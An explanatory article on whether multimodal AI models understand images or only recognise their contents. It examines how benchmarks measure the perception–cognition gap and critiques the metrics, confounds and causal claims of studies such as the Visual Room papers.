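# The gap between recognising and understanding images in multimodal models

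## What separates recognising an image from understanding it?

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images, and sometimes video, as input alongside text, and answers in text. Such models name objects, read signs and describe scenes, often very well. The question of whether a system that can list a picture's contents also understands what the picture means is older than these models. Understanding the meaning includes grasping what the people in the picture feel, what they are about to do and why something happened. Researchers usually call the two abilities perception and cognition, and measure both by asking a model questions about images and counting the correct answers.

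*Seeing is Not Understanding* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a photograph of someone crying, captioned "Finally got my acceptance letter!" A model that reports "a person is crying", but cannot say whether from grief or joy, has described what is visible correctly and missed the point of the post. The example is an illustration, not a recorded failure of a particular model, but it shows much of what makes the problem difficult. Tears of grief and joy can look alike, and here the caption distinguishes them, together with the common knowledge that people apply for places they want.

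### From pixels to words

*Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) describes a typical multimodal model as consisting of an image encoder, a connector and a language model.

The encoder cuts the picture into a grid of small squares called patches. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on these models, gives 16 by 16 pixels as an example size. At that size, a picture 480 pixels on each side becomes 900 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through layers in which each one picks up information from the others. By the end, the vector for a patch of cheek can carry information about the whole face.

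The language model also works on vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word), but its vectors follow a different scheme from the encoder's. The connector, often a very small neural network, converts from one scheme to the other. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the arrangement in a form that simplifies to

p(a | x, q) = f(a | [P(E(x)); emb(q)])

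where x is the image, q the question and a the answer. E is the encoder, P the connector, emb(q) the list of vectors for the question, and f the language model. The square brackets mean that the two lists of vectors stand end to end, so the language model takes in the converted patches exactly as if they were words. Their own system shows the division of labour unusually clearly. They trained only the connector, about 50 million parameters, and left a 400-million-parameter encoder and a 743-billion-parameter language model as they were. Most developers now train the encoder and the language model together, which makes the seams harder to find.

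The language model then writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the image vectors, the question and what it has written so far, and continues with one of the likelier tokens. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) points out that in most current models the image comes before the question and each position can draw only on earlier ones, so the image vectors hold the same information whatever the question is. Such a model answers "What colour is her coat?" and "Why is she crying?" from identical image vectors and by the same procedure, and no component in its design corresponds to a point where seeing stops and understanding begins.

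### How researchers score an answer

Visual question answering is the task of answering a question about an image. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed the free-form version and collected about 760,000 questions on some 250,000 photographs and clip-art scenes. The basic measure is accuracy, the share of questions a system answers correctly.

It is hard to decide what counts as correct when a system can answer in any words. Agrawal and colleagues collected ten human answers to each question. An answer got full marks if at least three people had given it word for word, two thirds of a mark if two had, and a third if one had. Exact matching penalises harmless variation. *Visual question answering* (2025), a survey, gives the example of "dog" being marked wrong because the label was "dogs". In GQA, another well-known dataset, the only accepted answer to "Who is holding the bat?"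 was "batter", and *'Just because you are right, doesn't mean I am wrong'* (2021) argues that "batsman" and "hitter" were just as good. The problem is worse for questions about feelings, since "relieved", "overjoyed" and "proud" would all suit the person with the acceptance letter.

Multiple choice removes the wording problem and brings in guessing. The chance level is the score that random guessing would earn: 50% on yes/no questions, 25% with four options. It varies a good deal between tests, and a raw score means little without it. Lee and colleagues' system, built on the language model GLM-5.2, scored 56.8% on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions from many academic subjects, and 50.9% on six single-image tasks from BLINK, which covers basic visual skills such as judging relative depth. The two scores look similar. Guessing earns 12.2% on MMMU-Pro and 41.9% on those BLINK tasks, so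 the BLINK result is only nine points better than a blindfolded guesser's. (Chance is not the only floor, either: with the images withheld, the same system still got 42.3% of MMMU-Pro right.)

Options can also give the answer away. A survey, *Visual Question Answering* (2016), describes a system that received only the candidate answers, without the image or the question, and still rivalled baselines that had all three. In *MMBench*, Liu, Duan and colleagues (2023) ask each question several times with the options in rotated order and give credit only if the model answers correctly every time. A model guessing at random on a four-option question would pass this test once in 256 attempts on average.

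### Where benchmark authors draw the line

A perception question asks about what is visible in the image, such as objects, colours, text, counts or positions. A cognition question asks about something the viewer must infer from what is visible, such as an emotion, an intention or a cause. The samples in Li and colleagues' *Seeing is Not Understanding* are typical. Its perception questions ask for the main colour of a car or whether there is a cat in the picture. Its cognition questions ask which emotion a post's author wants to convey, or what effect arises from a photograph of a candle in an energy-saving-bulb box with the text "My new energy-saving bulb arrived".

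The distinction between recognising and understanding an image was present at the start of visual question answering, before anyone measured it. Agrawal and colleagues told their question writers to imagine a smart robot that could name every object, recognise the scene and read people's expressions and poses, and then to stump it with a question any human could answer. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, describe a later move from "what" questions to "why" and "how" questions, largely because older tests had become too easy.

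*From Recognition to Cognition* (2018) is the clearest early statement of the difference. It introduced Visual Commonsense Reasoning, a test of 290,000 multiple-choice problems about stills from films. About 38% of the questions ask why or how, and others ask what people are feeling or what will happen next. A system chooses one of four answers, then one of four justifications, so guessing gets 25% on the answers and 6.25% on both steps together. To stop systems from learning what a correct answer sounds like, the researchers reused each correct answer as a wrong option for three other questions. People chose the right answer 91% of the time and got both steps right 85% of the time. The best visual question answering system at the time scored 46% and 17%, and the researchers' own model, built for the task, scored 65% and 44%. These scores are for 2018 systems and don't show how current models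 perform.

Each problem in Visual Commonsense Reasoning came with labelled boxes around the people and objects in the image, because the researchers considered recognition already reliable. The test therefore compared machines with people on cognition and had no separate perception score.

*MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines perception as recognising specific objects, including their existence, number, position and colour, and cognition as combining what the model has perceived with the knowledge in its language model to deduce a more complex answer. Ten of its fourteen subtasks test perception and four test cognition. Each image comes with two yes/no questions, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no. A subtask score adds the percentage of questions answered correctly to the percentage of images with both answers right, for a maximum of 200. Random guessing has an expected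 score of 75 per subtask, or 300 of the 800 points for cognition. Among thirty models, OpenAI's GPT-4V had the highest cognition score, 517, while the tenth-placed model scored 331, only 31 points above the score expected from guessing.

GPT-4V came only tenth on perception, with 1,409 points out of 2,000, partly because it scored 0 out of 200 on recognising celebrities, where guessing would be expected to earn 75. The model most likely declined to identify people, which would have lost it up to 200 points in a ranking meant to measure how well models see.

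MME's cognition tasks were commonsense questions, arithmetic, translation from Chinese and reading code, and none involved feelings or intentions. Fu and colleagues called it obvious that cognition depends on perception, but MME could not test this. Each image belonged to a single subtask, so a model's cognition answer could not be compared with a perception answer about the same image. Later benchmarks, including *Visual Room 2.0* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), included both kinds of question about the same image. Researchers then began to speak of a perception–cognition gap, by which they mean either how far a model's cognition score falls below its perception score or how often it gets cognition questions wrong on images it has perceived correctly.

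### Why the line is not sharp

For a photograph of a smiling woman, the question "Is she smiling?" usually counts as perception and "Is she happy?" as cognition. Both answers can rest on the same few patches around the mouth. A model that has merely learned that smiles go with happiness will answer both correctly, using no more inference for the second question than for the first. This shortcut fails on a polite smile or on someone weeping over good news, but the failure will not show up in the scores of a benchmark with few such pictures.

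Benchmark authors also disagree about which tasks count as perception. Liu and colleagues split MMBench into perception (gathering information from the senses) and reasoning (drawing conclusions from it). Yet according to *OFFSIDE* (2025), MMBench's "coarse perception" category includes the overall emotion an image conveys, whether happy, sad or anxious. *Visual Room 2.0* puts both emotion and action recognition under cognition, although the same team's *Seeing is Not Understanding* counted actions among the things a model perceives. So "a person is crying", which the model in the opening example was supposed to have perceived, could be a perception answer in one scheme and a cognition answer in another. Agrawal and colleagues listed "Is this man crying?" as activity recognition in 2015.

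Knowledge is similarly hard to classify. MME counts naming the actor in a photograph as perception, although Fu and colleagues acknowledge that such questions mostly test what the model knows. It counts translating a few printed Chinese words as cognition. *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (2025) lists knowledge separately from perception and reasoning, and notes another scheme that runs from perception through reasoning to creativity.

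The distinction between recognising and understanding an image is real, but it is a matter of degree. Judging whether a caption is sarcastic depends more on things outside the picture than naming the colour of a car does. The size of the gap between average recognition and understanding scores therefore depends partly on how researchers classify borderline cases, and two benchmarks that report a "cognition" score may measure rather different things.

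### Three places where an answer can fail

Labelling the question does not show where the model went wrong. *HumanSightBench* (2026) notes that a score for final answers combines errors from misread visual facts, ambiguous wording, missing background knowledge and faulty reasoning. If a model is shown the tearful photograph with its caption and answers that the author is in mourning, it could have gone wrong at any of three points.

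The encoder may never have extracted the relevant detail. If the face fills only a few patches, or the picture is blurred, the encoder's vectors may contain no information about the tears. The model is then guessing from the posture or the room, and better reasoning cannot recover what is missing.

A model may extract information from an image without using it. Veikherman and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a red traffic light that a model calls green. Perhaps nothing in the model's internal vectors encodes "red", which they call a visual-representation failure. Or perhaps "red" is encoded but the model didn't use it when writing the answer, which they call a visual-utilization failure. The reply is "green" in both cases, so a reader can't tell from the text alone which failure occurred. Missing evidence calls for a better encoder, and neglected evidence calls for better ways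 of finding and routing information. Naming a traffic light's colour is a plain perception question, so models evidently can neglect available evidence in perception as well as in cognition.

A model may also extract the information from an image and use it, but draw a wrong inference. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) show a model a moth and ask where the species is native. It answers the east coast of North America. Asked whether the insect is a pale tussock moth, it correctly says yes, but that moth is native to Europe and Asia. In their other example, a model is shown a photograph of the Mukden Palace, which is in Shenyang, and says it is in Beijing. A follow-up question reveals that the model mistook the building for the Forbidden City, which is in Beijing, so its error was in recognition rather than geography.

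When a model recognises the image but still answers wrongly, Vo and colleagues ask again with the name written into the question. If the model now answers correctly, it had the fact but failed to retrieve it from the picture. If it is still wrong, they conclude that it probably lacks the fact. The procedure suits moths and palaces, which have names and agreed facts. The crying person has no name to supply, so the nearest equivalent would be to tell the model in words that the person is in tears and see whether it then takes the acceptance letter into account. Vo and colleagues also warn that their categories describe how a model behaves under particular tests, and that an error can have more than one source. For example, a model that only weakly detects the tears may also rely most heavily on a stock association between crying and loss.

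## How do benchmarks turn the difference into a number?

Tracing one wrong answer to its source, as Vo and colleagues did with the moth and the palace, takes a series of follow-up questions about a single picture. Benchmarks are a cruder method, in which researchers check whether a model has seen an image correctly, ask it what the image means, and count the errors over hundreds of images. Two studies from 2025, with three authors in common, did this most directly. One reported a perception–cognition gap of 17.1% and the other a gap of 8.0 points, but the two figures measure different things.

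Both studies borrow from the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rule book, well enough to convince everyone outside the room that they understand. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols by rule is not understanding. In *Are MLMs Trapped in the Visual Room?*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2025) replace the messages with pictures. Their operator follows manuals to record every face and object, and can even correctly say that a post is sarcastic, without understanding any of it. Because this operator makes no mistakes and a benchmark can only count mistakes, no score could confirm or refute the argument, and the studies have to be judged on their error counts.

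### Errors after a correct description

Zhang and colleagues collected 1,024 posts from Reddit, a discussion site divided into topic communities. Of these, 924 contain an image and 100 a video, and all include a short text. About half are sarcastic. These came from communities devoted to sarcasm, irony and satire, and the people who posted them had tagged them as sarcastic, so the labels don't depend on anyone else's interpretation. The rest came from communities such as r/love, r/cute and r/happy. The cognition question is always whether the post is sarcastic, and random guessing scores about 50%. This way of collecting posts probably makes the question easier, because a post about a kitten is more likely to come from r/cute than from r/satire, so a model can get a fair number of answers right from the subject alone.

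For the perception test, two annotators wrote a description of each image without seeing the post's text, and a third reviewed it. These reference descriptions run to between 50 and 150 words and leave out any emotional interpretation. The model describes the image as well, and the researchers compute how close its description comes to the reference:

similarity = ½ × cosine similarity + ½ × rating by a language model

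Cosine similarity compares the two texts after a program has turned each into a vector. The rating came from Claude 3.7, a model made by Anthropic. An image counts as correctly perceived if the similarity reaches 0.8, and only those images enter the calculation of the gap:

Gap = P(wrong answer | perception correct)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the gap is the share of wrong sarcasm answers among the images that the model described well enough. The model's conditional accuracy is 100% minus the gap. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4V described 835 of the 924 images well enough and judged 88.6% of those correctly, so its gap is 11.4%. The table gives the results for the six models tested on the images with a plain prompt.

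| Model | Images described correctly | Sarcasm accuracy, all images | Sarcasm accuracy after a correct description | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 835 | 85.6% | 88.6% | 11.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 816 | 85.4% | 87.3% | 12.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 798 | 82.0% | 89.6% | 10.4% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 769 | 81.3% | 80.6% | 19.4% |
| GLM-4V-Plus | 740 | 79.5% | 85.0% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 518 | 65.2% | 72.6% | 27.4% |

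The gaps in the table average 16.1%. The average was 18.2% with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, and the published 17.1% is the mean of the two. Random guessing would give a gap of about 50%, so these models, all from early 2025 or before, were on average about two thirds of the way from guessing to a perfect score, and the best was about four fifths of the way. Neither study measured how people would do on the same posts.

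The order of the top three means little, because only 2.3 points separate first from third. Each one's gap was measured on about 800 images, which gives it a margin of error of roughly two points either way.

Comparisons further down the table have a worse problem, because each model's gap is calculated only on the images it described correctly. That was 835 images for GPT-4V and 518 for DeepSeek-VL, and the images a weak model can describe are probably the simpler ones. When Zhang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-VL to reason step by step, it described 674 images correctly instead of 518, and its gap grew from 27.4% to 33.3%. Part of that rise may come from harder images that the first calculation left out, so the larger gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model's understanding got worse.

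The formula also doesn't account for how often the model fails to recognise what an image shows. Zhang and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 posts from a humour community. GPT-4V described 85 of them correctly and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 74, yet their gaps were nearly the same, at 11.8% and 12.2%.

The average gap of 55.4% on videos comes from two small models, LongVU and Chat-UniVi, which with the plain prompt described only 34 and 27 of the 100 clips well enough to count. Chat-UniVi's gap of 51.8% is about what random guessing would produce, with a margin of error of nearly 20 points. LongVU's gap of 71.9% is worse than chance, which a simple failure to understand would not easily explain. On all 100 clips, LongVU's accuracy was 45.8%, but its F1 score, which combines how many sarcastic clips a model catches with how often it is right when it calls a clip sarcastic, was only 10.3.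 These scores are consistent with calling about ten clips sarcastic and being right about three of them. LongVU apparently answered "not sarcastic" to nearly everything, which would produce a high gap without testing comprehension if most of the clips it described well were sarcastic. Zhang and colleagues also give the pass mark for videos as 0.65 in one place and 0.7 in another.

For images, too, the size of the gap depends on who judges the descriptions and how strictly. GPT-4V's descriptions had an average similarity of 0.863, not far above the pass mark, so a slightly higher pass mark could have removed many images from the count. Claude 3.7 was both a judge and one of the models tested. It ranked second on perception with the plain prompt and first with the step-by-step one. A model is likely to rate descriptions in its own style more highly, though these rankings do not prove that Claude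 3.7 did so.

### Two quantities with one name

In *Visual Room 2.0*, the second study, Li and colleagues repeat the conditional formula in an appendix, but their headline figure is the other kind of gap, the average perception score minus the average cognition score. The two gaps can differ widely on the same answers.

An older dataset gives a clear case. Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues (2020), in *SQuINTing at VQA Models*, took questions that need reasoning, such as "Is the banana ripe enough to eat?", and had online workers write the perception questions behind them, such as "Are the bananas mostly green or yellow?" They then put both kinds to Pythia, a leading system of 2018, and sorted the pairs of answers into four groups:

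| | Perception question right | Perception question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning question right | 50.1% | 19.7% |
| Reasoning question wrong | 17.4% | 12.8% |

Pythia answered 67.5% of the perception questions and 69.8% of the reasoning questions correctly. Subtracting one score from the other shows no gap, because Pythia scored 2.3 points higher on reasoning. The conditional formula gives a gap of 17.4 / 67.5, or 26%.

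The conditional formula cannot give a negative result, and it gives zero only if the model makes no mistakes on the images it perceived. Ambiguous questions and mislabelled posts increase the result. Subtraction can give zero for a model that is bad at both tasks, and it does not show whether the errors fall on the same images.

Some of Pythia's correct reasoning answers are also doubtful. In 28% of the cases where it got the reasoning question right, it got the perception question wrong, which is like calling the bananas ripe but green. Selvaraju and colleagues suspect that it relied on shortcuts learned from the training data. Neither definition of the gap reveals this problem, since subtraction counts these answers as correct cognition and the conditional formula excludes them.

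### The difference between two averages

Li and colleagues chose 350 of 2,000 Reddit posts, each with an image and text, from communities for sad, happy, humorous and sarcastic material. Each post has six questions, three for perception and three for cognition, at levels they call low, middle and high. Ten models answered the questions, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were then among the strongest available. They averaged 79.1% on perception and 71.1% on cognition. All ten did better on perception, so the direction of the gap is clear for these questions, but its size is harder to interpret.

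| Level | Perception questions | Average | Cognition questions | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Colours, shapes, parts of the image | 85.3% | Text matching, whether one statement follows from another, actions | 82.3% | 3.1 points |
| Middle | Objects, printed text, type of scene | 82.9% | Emotion, sarcasm, humour | 69.9% | 13.0 points |
| High | Written description of the scene | 69.0% | Causes, intentions, social relations, common sense | 61.1% | 7.9 points |

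The differences are calculated from the unrounded scores. The 8.0-point gap is the mean of a small, a medium and a large gap, and the largest is at the level where the questions turn to emotion, sarcasm and humour. The table also shows that the models scored well below their low-level cognition result (82.3%) on high-level perception (69.0%). They did worse at describing a scene to the researchers' satisfaction than at matching a text or naming an action, which should not happen if cognition is simply a step above perception.

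Part of the reason is the format. Five of the six questions are multiple choice, but the high-level perception question asks for a free description, which passes if its similarity to a reference description reaches 0.75, a pass mark the researchers chose. Without that question, the perception average rises to 84.1% and the gap becomes 13.0 points. If the pass mark were raised until only 45% of descriptions passed, the gap would disappear without any change in the models. One of the ten models, DeepSeek VL-7B, already had a pass rate of 46.8%.

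The levels also have no common scale, since nothing in the design ensures that a low-level perception question is as hard as a low-level cognition question. Selvaraju and colleagues had warned about this, pointing out that asking how many round yellow objects lie to the right of the smallest square object is a pure perception question, but arguably harder than asking whether a banana is ripe. On a benchmark made up of such questions, models could easily score higher on cognition than on perception. The 8-point gap is between scores on a set of fairly ordinary perception questions and a set of cognition questions about jokes, moods and motives.

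Averaging also hides large differences between models, and a smaller gap does not always mean a better model. GPT-5's gap was 4.0 points, while that of Qwen 2.5 VL-7B, a much smaller model, was 15.3. DeepSeek VL-7B had the lowest cognition score of all (58.8%), but its gap was only 6.1 points, smaller than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 9.4. Gemini was the best of the ten at perception and second best at cognition. DeepSeek's gap is smaller because it also does poorly at perception.

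A single cognition score is questionable here because the three levels of cognition don't seem to measure roughly the same ability. Li and colleagues tested how well the models' ranking at one level predicts their ranking at another, using Spearman's correlation, which compares orders and ignores the size of the differences. The correlation was 0.82 between the middle and high levels, but only 0.07 between the low and middle levels. Models that were good at text matching and entailment were not especially good at emotion and sarcasm.

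### Does cognition depend on perception?

*Visual Room 2.0* claims that cognition does not causally depend on perception, based mainly on one comparison. Li and colleagues rescored each model's cognition answers, counting only posts on which it had answered all three perception questions correctly. The average barely changed, at 71.4% compared with 71.1% for all posts. By level, the change was +0.1 points at the low level, +1.3 at the middle and −0.4 at the high one.

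Comparing the posts a model perceived correctly with all the posts can hide a real effect, because the first group makes up much of the second. Comparing them with the posts it misperceived is more informative. Li and colleagues don't report how many posts the models perceived correctly, but the perception scores imply that the average is between 37% and 69%. Even at 69%, accuracy on the remaining posts would be about 70%, only a point or so lower. In this dataset the two kinds of score are almost unrelated.

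The same check on the first study gives a different picture. Five of the six image models judged sarcasm better after a correct description than overall, by between 1.9 and 7.6 points, and only Qwen-VL-Plus did slightly worse. The formula for splitting a total into parts gives the accuracy on the images that the model described badly:

overall accuracy = s × (accuracy after a correct description) + (1 − s) × (accuracy after a poor one)

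where s is the share of images described correctly. For GPT-4V, s is 0.904, and the missing term comes out at about 57%, against 88.6% after a correct description. Over the six models the averages are about 60% and 84%. These are rough estimates. Gemini 2.0 Flash's comes out at 34%, worse than guessing, which suggests that the two sets of scores came from separate runs. Still, a difference of this size is hard to square with the idea that seeing doesn't matter, and Zhang and colleagues themselves concluded that sarcasm recognition improves dramatically once a model perceives an image accurately.

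The two studies used different tests of perception, and this probably explains most of the disagreement. In the first, the reference descriptions average 96 words and cover people, objects and setting. In the second, two of the three perception questions ask about things like the main colour of a car, and the reference for the third averages 24 words. One of the first study's posts shows a laptop with a blue error screen, captioned "Best laptop ever!" The joke depends on the error screen. A model could name the colour of the desk and confirm that there is a cup next to the laptop, but miss the error screen. Its perception would then count as perfect, and its wrong answer about the joke would count as a failure of understanding. A model that misnames the colour of the desk could still get the joke. If most perception questions are of this kind, correct answers to them will be a poor predictor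 of cognition, however strongly cognition depends on seeing the right details.

The longer descriptions only partly solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that 89% of their descriptions mention people, but only 48% mention facial expressions and 42% mention specific actions, so a description could match its reference closely without mentioning a face.

In some of Li and colleagues' cases, models correctly identified the relevant details. In one, GPT-5 correctly reported a dog's cheerful expression and the happy tone of the dialogue, but missed the sadness implied by the events of the story. Such cases best fit the claim that seeing is not understanding. They show that correct perception is not enough for correct cognition, which few people would dispute, but they don't show that it is unnecessary, as the claim that cognition is "not causally dependent" on perception requires.

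Two experiments in the same pair of studies changed what the model had to work with, which is closer to a causal test than sorting its answers afterwards. Zhang and colleagues added the human-written description to the prompt. DeepSeek-VL, by far the worst at describing images, rose from 65.2% to 76.2% on the sarcasm question. Claude, Qwen and GLM moved by less than two points, and GPT-4V and Gemini fell by more than four. That is roughly what one would expect if poor perception was holding back the weakest model and not the others, although it doesn't explain why a correct description should do harm. (Zhang and colleagues suggest that it was redundant or confusing.)

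In the other experiment, Li and colleagues asked the questions in sequence, from simple perception to complex reasoning, and kept the earlier questions and answers in the context. Most models improved, some by up to 15% on high-level cognition, though Gemini 2.0 Flash got worse. Since the image and the final question stayed the same, the gains suggest that working through the visual details first helps with cognition. But the sequence also included easier cognition questions, and an earlier answer about the post's mood may have helped more than one about its colours.

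Li and colleagues compared the average perception and cognition scores of ten models. The Pearson correlation between the two scores was 0.81, where 1 would mean that the models lie on a straight line. The Spearman correlation, which compares the models' rankings, was only 0.15. They took the contrast as a sign that the two abilities merely rise together with a model's general capacity.

A simpler explanation is that one model produced the high correlation. DeepSeek VL-7B averaged 64.9% on perception, and every other model averaged at least 79%. It sits alone in the bottom corner of a scatter plot, so a line from there to the cluster of the other nine fits well whatever the order inside the cluster. Without DeepSeek, the Pearson correlation computed from the published scores falls from 0.81 to about 0.15. Eight of the remaining nine models have perception averages between 79.2% and 81.4%.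 With 1,050 perception questions, the margin of error on each average is more than two points, so these eight are practically tied, and their scores can't show whether better perception goes with better understanding. The correlation therefore supports neither causal dependence nor independence.

Two months earlier, in *Seeing is Not Understanding*, Li and colleagues had also used 350 Reddit posts from the same four categories, and wrote that their results "validate that perception is the foundation of cognition". The evidence there was no stronger, because they asked the cognition questions only about posts on which a model had averaged above 75% on perception, which left no badly perceived posts to compare with.

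### Matching the two questions

A conditional score is informative only if the perception question is well chosen. Selvaraju and colleagues checked whether the answers to their sub-questions contained what the reasoning question needed by giving workers the sub-questions and answers without the image, then asking them the reasoning question. At least two out of three workers got it right 89.3% of the time, compared with 52% when workers had neither image nor sub-questions. With perception questions chosen this way, success on perception and reasoning is connected. Calculated from the four groups of answers above, Pythia's accuracy on the reasoning question was 74% when it had answered the perception question correctly and 61% when it had not. Some of the 13-point difference may come from easy images on which Pythia gets both questions right, but the near-zero result of *Visual Room 2.0* does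 not hold for such systems in general.

Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning*, measured the gap by comparing scores on matched questions. They took 200 questions about how objects move and what people are trying to do in videos, and paired each with a control about something in the same frames that a viewer has to recognise first, such as whether an object is present. Six of seven models got between 70.5% and 86.0% of the controls right, 32.5 to 50.5 points more than they got on the original questions. Gu and colleagues then used McNemar's test, which takes the pairs where a model got only one question right and checks whether the correct answers are split evenly between controls and originals. For these six models, the split was far too uneven to be plausibly due to chance. The seventh, the small Qwen3-VL-2B,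 scored 40.5% on the controls and 38.0% on the originals, so it was still limited mainly by recognition.

The differences here are four to six times the 8 points of *Visual Room 2.0*, but that doesn't make these models so much worse at understanding. Some of the gap comes from ordinary difficulty, because the researchers had prompted the generator of the original questions to look for models' weaknesses, while the controls ask plain facts. A model can also recognise one necessary element without having seen everything the question needs. It may detect a ball in the video but lose track of it two seconds later, which is a failure of seeing that the control would miss.

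Lucky guesses are another source of error. A model that doesn't know the colour of the car may guess it correctly, pass the perception test and then have its wrong cognition answer counted as a failure to understand. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, measured this effect in text-only language models that had to combine facts, for example to work out whether the telephone or flight came first. The usual method counts a failure whenever a model gets each part right once and the whole wrong. Yu and colleagues also required the model to answer correctly about each fact when the question was worded in several ways. This removed 15–44% of the cases that had passed the usual test, and the usual method had overstated the failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 points. Nobody has made the same correction for the Visual Room scores. A correction of similar size would account for a considerable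 part of the 10–13% gaps of the leading models in the first study.

Researchers using the conditional measure have since become more careful about what it shows. In *VRIQ* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, a model first describes the puzzle as if to someone who cannot see it and then solves it. A judge decides whether the description is correct, and the researchers calibrated this judge against human annotators for every model in the analysis, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Like the Visual Room studies, *VRIQ* reports conditional accuracy, but it calls its labels "diagnostic signals" and does not treat them as a causal division between perception and reasoning. A model's description may leave out things the model detected, and its answer may not depend on the description.

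Researchers can test whether an answer depends on seeing by changing what the model sees, or what it does with it, and keeping the rest fixed. *Seeing is not Enough* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions such as "What color is the car?" about photographs showing several cars. The right response is to list the cars or ask which one is meant. Asked plainly, all five models tested named a single colour almost every time. When the candidates were marked in the image to make them easier to see, GPT-5.4-mini got only 0.7% correct. When the marks came with an instruction to inspect the candidates, judge whether there is only one, and then decide, it reached 88.8%. Three of the other models showed much the same pattern, but marks alone took Gemini 3.1 Pro from 3% to 76%. Poor visual access therefore does not explain the failures of the other four models. It is less certain that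 they lacked understanding. From the instruction, a model learns how to use what it sees, but also that asking "which car?" is an acceptable reply, and a model could understand the photograph and still fail because it didn't know that.

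## How can a wrong answer be traced to seeing or to reasoning?

Researchers look for the source of a wrong answer by asking the model more questions about the same image, giving it part of the solution, replacing the image with words, or having it describe the image before it answers. These methods can give different results for the same model because each relies on a different definition of seeing.

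### Questions about the details

The most direct method is to ask the model about the details that a problem depends on. *MARVEL* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) pairs abstract visual puzzles with perception questions, such as how many panels a puzzle has. A model that miscounts the panels probably can't find the pattern that runs through them, however well it reasons.

The first version of VRIQ, from February 2026, took this method further, using puzzles like those in IQ tests. A model has to continue a sequence, fill in a grid, find the odd one out, or recognise an object after a rotation or from another angle. The researchers took puzzles that five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three small Qwen2.5-VL models) had got wrong, asked the models about colours, shapes, counts and positions, and had annotators sort the failures by cause. The annotators attributed a little over half of the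 failures to perception alone, about 43% to perception and reasoning together, and about 1% to reasoning alone. The researchers concluded that models face "an almost entirely perceptual bottleneck".

The 1% is less informative than it looks. On average, the models failed 31% of the colour questions, 60% of the shape questions, 74% of the counting questions and 58% of the position questions. If a puzzle depends on all four and the failures are independent, a model passes every question only about 3% of the time (0.69 × 0.40 × 0.26 × 0.42). If one failed question is enough to blame an error at least partly on perception, almost no error can count as pure reasoning, even for a model that reasons badly. We can conclude from these questions that the models saw poorly, but not that they would have solved the puzzles with better sight.

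A correct answer to a question about a detail in an image is hard to interpret because the question itself can direct the model to that detail. For example, "How many dots are in the third panel?" specifies where to look and what to count. Without that prompt, the same model may never take the dots into account.

### Hints in stages

Researchers can instead supply part of the solution and see whether the answer improves. In *PuzzleVQA* (2024), another set of abstract puzzles, Chia, Toh and colleagues gave models the correct reasoning in stages, starting with what is in the image, then adding the pattern, and finally how the pattern leads to the answer. For a ring of alternating red and blue circles with one left blank, the first hint lists the colours in order, the second adds that they alternate, and the third applies that rule to the blank. If accuracy jumps after the first hint, the model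 probably had trouble seeing the colours. If it jumps only after the second, the model probably had trouble finding the pattern.

Giving the model hints is a stronger test than asking it a separate question, but the diagnosis depends on the order of the hints. If the list of colours comes first, a model that can neither see the colours nor find the rule gains nothing from it, because it still can't find the rule. It improves only when given the rule, so finding the rule looks like its only problem. The list of colours may also help with reasoning as well as perception, because it reveals that colours matter and sizes don't.

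Board games make it easier to separate errors of seeing from errors of reasoning, since the rules are fixed and the true position of every piece is known. *Seeing Without Understanding*, a 2026 study, describes controlled tests of whether models can read the board, understand the rules and think ahead. When a model misread a board, it tended to misplace neighbouring pieces in the same direction. This pattern, which a count of wrong answers would not reveal, suggests that the models detected the pieces but lost track of where they were.

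### Replacing the picture with words

If a language model can answer a question from a description of the image, the description must have held enough information. Qiao, Duan and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *Prism* to score how well models see. A multimodal model describes the image, and a separate language model answers the question from the description without receiving the image. To compare models' perception, they always used GPT-3.5 as the language model and changed only the model that wrote the descriptions. To find out whether weak reasoning was holding a multimodal model back, they compared the model's own answers with those GPT-3.5 gave from its descriptions.

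The tests used MMStar, a benchmark chosen because its questions require the image and are unlikely to have appeared in training data. The size of a multimodal model's language model made little difference to its descriptions. GPT-3.5 got between 39.3% and 41.6% of the questions right when it worked from descriptions by versions of the open model LLaVA-NeXT with language models of 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters. Most of the small models also scored lower when they answered from the image themselves than when GPT-3.5 answered from their descriptions, so they had evidently described more than they could reason about.

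GPT-4o's results show a weakness of the method. GPT-4o scored 61.6% when it answered from the image and 61% when it answered from its own descriptions, but GPT-3.5 scored 54.5% when it answered from those descriptions. The 54.5% was supposed to measure GPT-4o's perception, but it evidently depends on GPT-3.5's reasoning as well. Some of the difference between the last two scores comes from the scoring. When GPT-3.5 declined to answer because the description held too few clues, Qiao and colleagues counted this as a failure of perception, whereas in the 61% run they replaced missing answers with random choices.

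The score also depends on how the description is requested. With a general instruction to describe the image, GPT-4o's descriptions led to an accuracy of only 48.4%. Accuracy was 54.5% when GPT-3.5 first read the question and told GPT-4o what to look for, although GPT-4o's ability to see was the same in both runs. Any description leaves out most of an image, and this method counts whatever is missing as unseen.

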